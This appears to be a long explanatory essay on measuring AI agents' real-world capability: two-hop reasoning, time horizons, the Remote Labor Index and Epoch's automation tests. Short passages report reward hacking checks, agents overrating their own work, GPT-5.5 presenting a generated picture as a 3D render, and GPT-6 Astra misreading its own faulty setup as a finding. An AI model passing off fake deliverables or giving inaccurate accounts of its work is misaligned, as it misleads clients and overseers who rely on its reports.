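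Lukas Berglund and colleagues named a related failure the "reversal curse" in a 2024 paper. A model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Suppose a model's training data mentions a chess club only in the sentence "The treasurer of the Alder Street chess club is Mona Reyes." The model may learn to name Reyes when asked for the treasurer but be unable to answer when asked what Mona Reyes does, because it was trained to predict the name from the club and never the club from the name. If the sentence is in the context window, the problem mostly goes away, because the model can look up either the name or the club.

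Real facts are a poor test of two-hop reasoning because a model may have read the final answer somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore trained models on facts about invented people. For example, a model learned separately that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and was then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts. They did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they couldn't.

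The order in which the model's layers look up facts can't explain its complete failure. If a model looks up Hay's birthplace in its tenth layer but finds out who Russ married only in its twentieth, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But facts scattered at random through the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order, and the model still failed.

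The models succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same document, or when one came from pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. So the failure had a lot to do with the artificial way the models had learned the facts, and the experiment doesn't show that models can't combine facts silently.

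Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, went back to real facts but combined them in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
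| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium's atomic number is 34, the 34th state is Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". The model failed the same question about rhodium, where the answer is Utah's motto, "Industry". Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning and had to suppress it indirectly, so there is a small chance that some of these answers involved hidden reasoning.

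In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with such combinations. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Three years later, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a harder version, which asks for the name of an element, Gemini answered correctly about 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did.

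Recalling facts seems harder for a strong model than linking them. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Smaller models did worse in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which trained models of up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. None reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the prompt contained all the facts they needed. Combining facts without writing out the steps apparently requires a large model or a great deal of training.

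None of this is much of an obstacle for an agent that can write out its reasoning, provided it knows which facts to combine. The question about Russ's spouse makes clear which facts are needed.

### Patel's question

Discoveries often start when someone notices, unprompted, that two facts belong together. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist why language models hadn't done this. Patel said the models had memorized almost everything people have written, yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries but nobody had asked them. By February 2025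 he was less sure, and Patel said he hadn't heard a good answer from anyone.

In 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested in *LLM Daydreaming* two reasons why language models might not produce major new ideas. The first is that they can't learn from experience. Gwern knows of no one with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, who has ever produced such an idea. The second is that models think only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander, so a pun or a solution may come to someone in the shower years after they last thought about the subject.

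Gwern proposed imitating this with a "day-dreaming loop":

1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a critic score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Save the good ideas in the store, where they can take part in later pairs.

This works only if good ideas are easier to recognize than to produce. It would also be expensive, because almost all pairs are useless. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and a pair that produced nothing useful last year may be worth checking again after the store has grown. Gwern roughly guesses that it would cost 20 to 100 times as much as ordinary use. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight, which may be why nobody offers it.

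The critic is the weakest part of the proposal. A loop that produces millions of ideas will produce many that only look good, and Gwern acknowledges that the search could find ideas the critic wrongly rates highly. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no program can read a proposed cure and tell whether it works. Harth's doubts about whether models can assess ideas apply most strongly to the critic.

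Patel's premise is now out of date. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they can find connections that experts missed. Those models presumably had fixed weights while they worked, so amnesia can't be the whole explanation for the earlier lack of discoveries. But someone had already stated those problems precisely and decided they were worth solving, while Patel was asking about connections that nobody had thought to look for.

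A better question, suggested by a reader of *LLM Daydreaming*, is whether any setup can get a model to find and recognize real scientific insights on its own at least as often as human scientists do. Answering it requires a record of failed attempts as well as discoveries. A fairer test would be to run Gwern's loop with a model whose training data stops at some date, using the scientific literature up to that date, and have the critic rank the results. If the top hundred included several connections that scientists published in the next few years, the loop would be worth paying for. If those connections appeared but ranked around ten-thousandth, the critic would be the part that needs fixing.

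### Learning on the job

Amnesia matters to an employer even in routine work. Hendrycks and colleagues test lasting memory with requests such as reformatting a balance sheet to match a standard that the user explained earlier in the week.

The usual way to keep such an explanation is retrieval. Software saves notes or past conversations, searches them for passages that resemble the new request, and puts the best matches in the context window. This works well for "What was the address I mentioned earlier?" It works less well for "Send Mrs. Ito the quarterly report" if the important note is that clients in Osaka want their figures in yen, because that note doesn't resemble the request. Hendrycks and colleagues call retrieval and very long contexts "capability contortions", meaning strengths used to compensate for a weakness. They argue that long contexts are too expensive and unwieldy for work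 that builds up over days or weeks, and that searching a database is no replacement for a memory of one's own experience. They may be right about the system's abilities, but an employer would be satisfied with either method if it got Mrs. Ito a report in yen.

The alternative is to train the model further, so that the new facts go into its weights. This can damage old abilities, and it takes a lot of preparation. To teach models two facts about each of 693 invented couples, Balesni and colleagues wrote every question and answer in 30 different wordings. With worked examples of how to combine the facts, this came to 68,580 training items. A new employee would need to hear each fact only once. The models also couldn't combine the new facts without writing out their reasoning, as they sometimes could with facts from pretraining. Further training can also make a model less reliable. Kalai and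 colleagues cite a 2024 finding that training on new information at first reduced invented answers and later increased them.

Some tests measure how well agents use notes from one task to the next. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes clear improvement across three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its failures and guesses but rarely consulted them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document and marked what it was unsure about, but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, verified what it found, turned the results into rules and applied them to later tasks. It verified answers to up to 73% of the questions.

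These are the habits of someone who learns on the job, and the later models clearly have more of them. But verifying more answers doesn't necessarily mean doing better work, and the strongest runs may not be typical. A more informative test would give one agent 50 similar assignments in a row with a manager's corrections, and give a copy of it the same assignments with its notes erased each time. Any growing difference in quality would be due to learning. Changing a policy halfway through would also test whether the agent can stop following a rule it has written down.

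### Scoring the whole profile

Hendrycks and colleagues combine these abilities and several others in a single score. Each of their ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 stands for the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. In October 2025 they gave GPT-4 27 and GPT-5 57:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
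| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 in reasoning and mathematics, but both scored zero for storing new memories. For retrieval, both earned four of the six points for coming up with ideas and words quickly, and none of the four points for avoiding invented answers. One question used to test for invented answers is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened.

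Some of GPT-5's marks are probably too low for current systems. Newer models invent answers less often, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that the latest ones are far better with images. An agent that keeps and consults its own notes might also earn a few points for storage if the examiner counts the notes as part of the system.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme for taking its ten abilities from an existing theory of human intelligence, which prevents developers from declaring success on whichever tests their model passes. The paper also notes that the scheme measures the breadth of a system's abilities, not whether it copes with new conditions, and leaves unclear whether the system may rely on a person to prompt it. A remote employee has to cope with new conditions and work without relying on someone else's prompts.

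A more common objection is that adding up the marks hides the gaps. A system could score 90 while being unable to remember anything new. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a percentage, and $n$ is ten. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and at $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, in which one zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati computes the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages over that range. GPT-5 then gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

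The lower figure shows how much a single zero can affect the score, but it isn't a very stable measurement. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is chosen. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage instead of zero, a difference in memory that hardly anyone would notice, its geometric mean would have been about 39% instead of 16%, and its overall score about 36% instead of 24%.

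Fourati also argues that the stricter score agrees better with hard reasoning tests, since GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version. That agreement looks like a coincidence, because a year later Chen's prize-winning program solved most of that contest's hidden puzzles without needing a lasting memory.

Neither score is adjusted for the job a system would do. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can keep a musical beat, but a system doesn't need that ability to prove theorems.

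## How long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures how big an assignment a system can take on, which a score out of 100 for a set of abilities doesn't show. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person would need for tasks that the system completes with 50% success. For GPT-6 Astra, this was a matter of minutes when the model had to answer without writing anything down, but it is about a working week when the model works as an agent, with tools and written reasoning.

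### Timing people and running agents

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
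2. The agent attempts the task six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores each result.
3. Reviewers look for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

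The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists them as 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five longer tasks in research engineering, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each task usually gets about four human attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

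The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from 20 hours to 40.

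Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. To find its 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of four to one, so $b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 40 hours, or about 8 hours. The same formula gives the other rows:

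| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 20 hours | 65% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

An agent with a 50% horizon of a full working week could still fail one in five day-long assignments. For many jobs the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon, and METR publishes both. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

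### Which half fails

An agent's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length comes partly from some tasks being harder for it than others, and partly from inconsistent results on the same task. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, which was close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

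Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If task length were all that mattered and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Errors also clustered on certain questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, even though they were much rarer there.

When an agent's failures cluster on certain tasks, a second attempt often fails too. An employer then can't rely on running the agent several times and keeping a result that passes inspection, as they could if failures were random. They need to know in advance which tasks suit the agent. The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide, since two tasks that each take a person two hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

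### From four minutes to a working week

Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced the measure in a METR paper in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks in the set from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The first five estimates below come from that release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote shortly after joining METR.

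| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

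The new tasks hardly changed the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019, but they shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The estimated length of task that GPT-4 could complete fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, so the faster trend is partly due to its choice of tasks, though the older tasks had also shown a speed-up.

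*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January release, uses 3.5 months as a typical doubling time for recent models, or about tenfold growth a year. It notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. METR's choice of tasks is therefore less likely to explain the whole speed-up.

By spring 2026, the best agents were failing too few of the test's tasks for their horizons to be measured reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was already more than 12 times the lower end. The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon without written reasoning added imaginary benchmarks because they also had too few tasks that the best agents failed.

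METR then extended the test and, on November 20, 2026, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The agents did much worse on a few added tasks that call for judgment.

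A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, halfway between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024. So the November result shows neither a slowdown nor a clear acceleration. It also fits the earlier measurement of Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Seven months of growth at the new rate would raise that to about 46 hours by September, when researchers were already testing Astra. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed between the two measurements.

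### Errors in the human times

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement, especially for long tasks. Timing a week-long task would mean paying several professionals for a week each, and some of them might fail. In January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. A result of one working week therefore mostly describes tasks that METR thinks would take a person a week.

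ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much errors of this kind could matter. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may be an average of a few attempts or somebody's guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a larger effect, moving every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

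The doubling time was much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reason is easy to see on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is too short by the same factor $k$, the true horizon is $kh$, and

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h.$$

Every point on the graph moves up by the same amount, so the slope stays the same. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 changes when agents reach a given horizon by only about four months.

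This reasoning fails if the error depends on the length of the task. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. These people's times would then be shorter than a typical professional's, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older models. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

METR's human times are also biased because they come only from successful attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours on a task isn't counted, while a colleague who finishes in three is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR believes its human times are too long in another respect, because the people it hires know less about a task than professionals who do similar work every day. Correcting for failures estimates how long a hired stranger takes, while correcting for familiarity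 estimates how long an insider would take.

### The shape of the curve

Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the horizon by ten always represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. It was close to METR's assumption for most task lengths, but between two and 30 minutes, the longer tasks in METR's set were hardly more difficult for an AI than the shorter ones.

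Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the revised estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The revised method also predicted results more accurately than the standard method on tasks that weren't used to fit it. The revision changes the estimates much less for recent models, whose horizons are well past the flat stretch.

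But the same thing could happen again at greater lengths. The longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian studied take about 30 hours, and they point out that the relationship between length and difficulty may not hold beyond that. If month-long tasks turned out to be no harder for agents than week-long ones, the horizon would rise sharply with little real progress. If they were much harder, the horizon would stall even while the agents kept improving. Readers can't tell from a graph of horizons alone which is happening, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relationship between length and difficulty alongside it.

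Reliability may improve at a different rate from the 50% horizon. In METR's formula, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, so if the slope stays the same, the two horizons grow at the same rate. They had done so for years, but readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had jumped while its 80% horizon was still close to the older trend. Agents may have begun to complete some very long tasks without becoming equally dependable on shorter ones, or the 50% estimate may have been too high by chance, as some METR staff suspected. Nguyen and Fithian's results favor chance to some extent, because a version of the formula with one slope for all the models predicted unseen results better, on nearly every measure, than a version with a separate slope for each model.

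### What a working week doesn't mean

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people, mainly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent can also be busy for a week without completing a week-long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such a task is a reasonable test of whether an agent can keep track of a long job, which is why agents' notes and summaries matter so much.

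The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor. A bookkeeper who has worked at a company for five years may close the month in a day, because they know which supplier bills late and where the odd invoices come from. A newcomer might need a week. An agent that can do the newcomer's week of work replaces one day of the bookkeeper's time, and only if it can find everything the newcomer would have found. Such an agent resembles Aschenbrenner's smart employee five minutes after arrival, except that it now gets much further before it needs to know the company.

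The tasks are tidier than most real work. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with complete instructions and a definition of success that a program can check. AI companies' training methods favor tasks that can be checked this way. In METR's original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In most jobs, people have to deal with others who want different things, and no program can determine whether the work was good.

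METR's later work found that, even within software, agents' results dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. For example, an agent might add a feature that passes every test, but copy code that already exists elsewhere, leave out the documentation and ignore the company's conventions. The work would pass automatic checks, but a colleague reviewing it would send it back. The remote worker standard requires work that an employer would accept, so a horizon based on automatic checks is too long for this purpose. The size of the overestimate probably depends on the job and on whether the agent can fix the problems once someone points them out.

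Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly makes sense in some fields, because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted success at understanding videos, and human time doesn't predict success on freelance projects at all.

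In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. According to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the 80% horizon on those tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale were roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

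Even if those figures are off by a factor of several, the gap is large, and its direction fits METR's own findings about messy work. But the comparison probably exaggerates it. Naam didn't have METR measurements of the companies' models, so the longer figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The two sets of human times may also describe people with different knowledge of the code. If the companies' figures are for employees who know it, a task listed as taking 16 minutes might take one of METR's newcomers an hour or two. Timing some newcomers on a sample of the companies' tasks would show how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from the agents' trouble with real work.

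## Paid work judged by professional standards

Giving agents jobs that professionals have already been paid to do is a more direct test of how they handle real work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from such jobs.

### 240 freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The team added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, leaving 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects and valued the work at about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some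 took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An agent receives a written brief and any input files, and must produce the finished work. Three people independently compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, with the majority deciding the result. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The team had tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

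The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team also audited every deliverable that the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

The comparison may also disadvantage the agents. Freelancers who sell a sample of their past work have some reason to choose a good one, and the paper doesn't report how often a second freelancer would match the first. Human freelancers would probably score well below 100% on this test. In other ways the test is easier than a job. It excludes work that involves talking to the client or working on a team, so the brief and files contain what the agent needs. An agent could score 100% and still be unable to manage a project or remember a client from one month to the next.

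### From six projects to 38

The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists later results up to July 2026. The last column converts the percentages into projects:

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
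| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, when the last three results came out. With 240 projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's true rate could be from about 11% to 21%, still far above Manus's. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current system would probably do better.

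The test setup improved along with the models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models worked inside Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding agents, with an added tool for looking at the screen and clicking. They had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in the original tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The team added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work.

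Running Opus 4.5 in this setup would show how much of the rise came from the setup. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same setup, so the model itself matters. An employer benefits whether the improvement comes from the model or the setup.

Fable 5 succeeded on about one project in six. If every attempt used its full $150 budget, each accepted deliverable would cost about $950, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost was lower because the team set the budget so that most attempts would finish below it, but paying a person to find the one good deliverable among the six would add to the cost.

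The paper's own measure of savings leaves out this waste. It compares the price of all the projects with what they would cost if a client used the cheapest successful method for each:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min\left(\text{cost}_{\text{human}},\ \text{cost}_{\text{AI}}\right)}{\sum \text{cost}_{\text{human}}}$$

If the AI fails, the formula sets the AI's cost to infinity, so the client pays the human's price. The formula leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt. That would be right for a client who knew in advance which projects the AI could do.

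### A ring, a bathroom and an automated judge

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise stone (a pointed oval) in place of the original rectangular, emerald-cut stone. The brief asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings and might satisfy someone who saw only a small picture. But the prongs that held the stone were rounded and looked carelessly made. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept the ring as finished.

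Jewelers often put V-shaped prongs over the tips of a marquise-cut stone because the tips chip easily. It would be interesting to ask Fable 5 how to set one. If it described the right prongs, it had the knowledge but either didn't apply it, couldn't model the shape, or couldn't see that the result was wrong.

Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface detail, so a client would have had nothing to build from.

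A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this. The team built an automated judge that was supposed to do so, an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, as the human judges had. They then tried it on two models it hadn't seen:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Ratio |
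|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The automated judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects when 15 should have passed, so at least 28 of its approvals were wrong. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's lack of skill. Checking a 3D model or an edited video requires operating professional software and looking carefully at the result, and agents do both badly. Earlier deliverables were often so poor that even an unskilled judge could reject them, but newer ones look good until someone examines them. The overestimate remained when the team tried other reasonable thresholds, which suggests that a badly chosen threshold was not the cause. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional work, is also less reliable than people, agreeing with human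 experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

A company that trained agents with a judge like this one would sometimes reward them for passing off a generated picture as a render. An employer who used one agent to check another's work would have the same problem.

### Long projects were no harder

METR's time horizon relies on agents failing more often as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals, each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. A success rate that stays roughly flat at 16% never crosses 50%, so no time horizon can be calculated from it.

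How long one of these tasks takes a person is a poor guide to how well an agent will do it. A skilled musician can transcribe a short recording quickly, and anyone can play a new game to see whether it works, but current agents do badly at both. Yet they need only minutes to finish some programming and digital art work that would take a person hours.

This result doesn't contradict METR's. Length could still make projects harder within each field, but a mixture of fields might hide the effect. For example, if the longest projects involved a lot of programming and the shortest were mostly music, agents might do equally well on both groups. Plotting success against length within each field would settle this, but with about ten projects per field and 38 successes in all, there isn't enough data yet. For a client with varied projects, the kind of project matters more than the number of hours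 it would take.

### One employer's own tasks

Freelance projects are one kind of remote work, and many are visual. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested agents on the work its own staff do. In the institute's earlier *How close is AI to taking my job?*, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks, mostly from his own job, and they failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted five kinds of task, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and graders scored their work on the criteria Epoch expects its employees to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of those criteria on average. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would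 have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

Both can be true because an agent completes a task only if it meets every requirement. With ten independent requirements and a 65% chance of meeting each, it would complete about 1.3% of tasks. To complete half of them, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent or equally difficult, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the agents often met the easier ones and missed the harder ones. If so, an agent could go from meeting 65% of requirements to 80% by improving on the easier ones and still not complete any tasks.

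The most revealing failure came when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set each model's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra treated these missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, rather than as a result of its own faulty setup.

Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. Lawsen's first objection to Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* was that some of the models had run out of room to write their answers. Astra's mistake also illustrates Rey's point about unexpected results, since the fault was in the apparatus. Poor vision and unfamiliar software can't explain the error, because Astra had set the limit itself and could have seen what had happened by looking at a few of the unfinished runs.

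Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when designing a graphic in Epoch's style. Although it had plenty of examples, it produced a chart so crowded that a reader would struggle to find the main point, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to infer a standard from examples.

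Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this work, which would count as progress under the remote worker standard. But the remaining tasks are by design ones that agents haven't mastered, so a count that included every retired task would better show the change over time.

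In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their high general scores didn't translate into finished work at this one small research organization. Other employers may be easier to satisfy or have more routine work.

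### GDPval and tidier assignments

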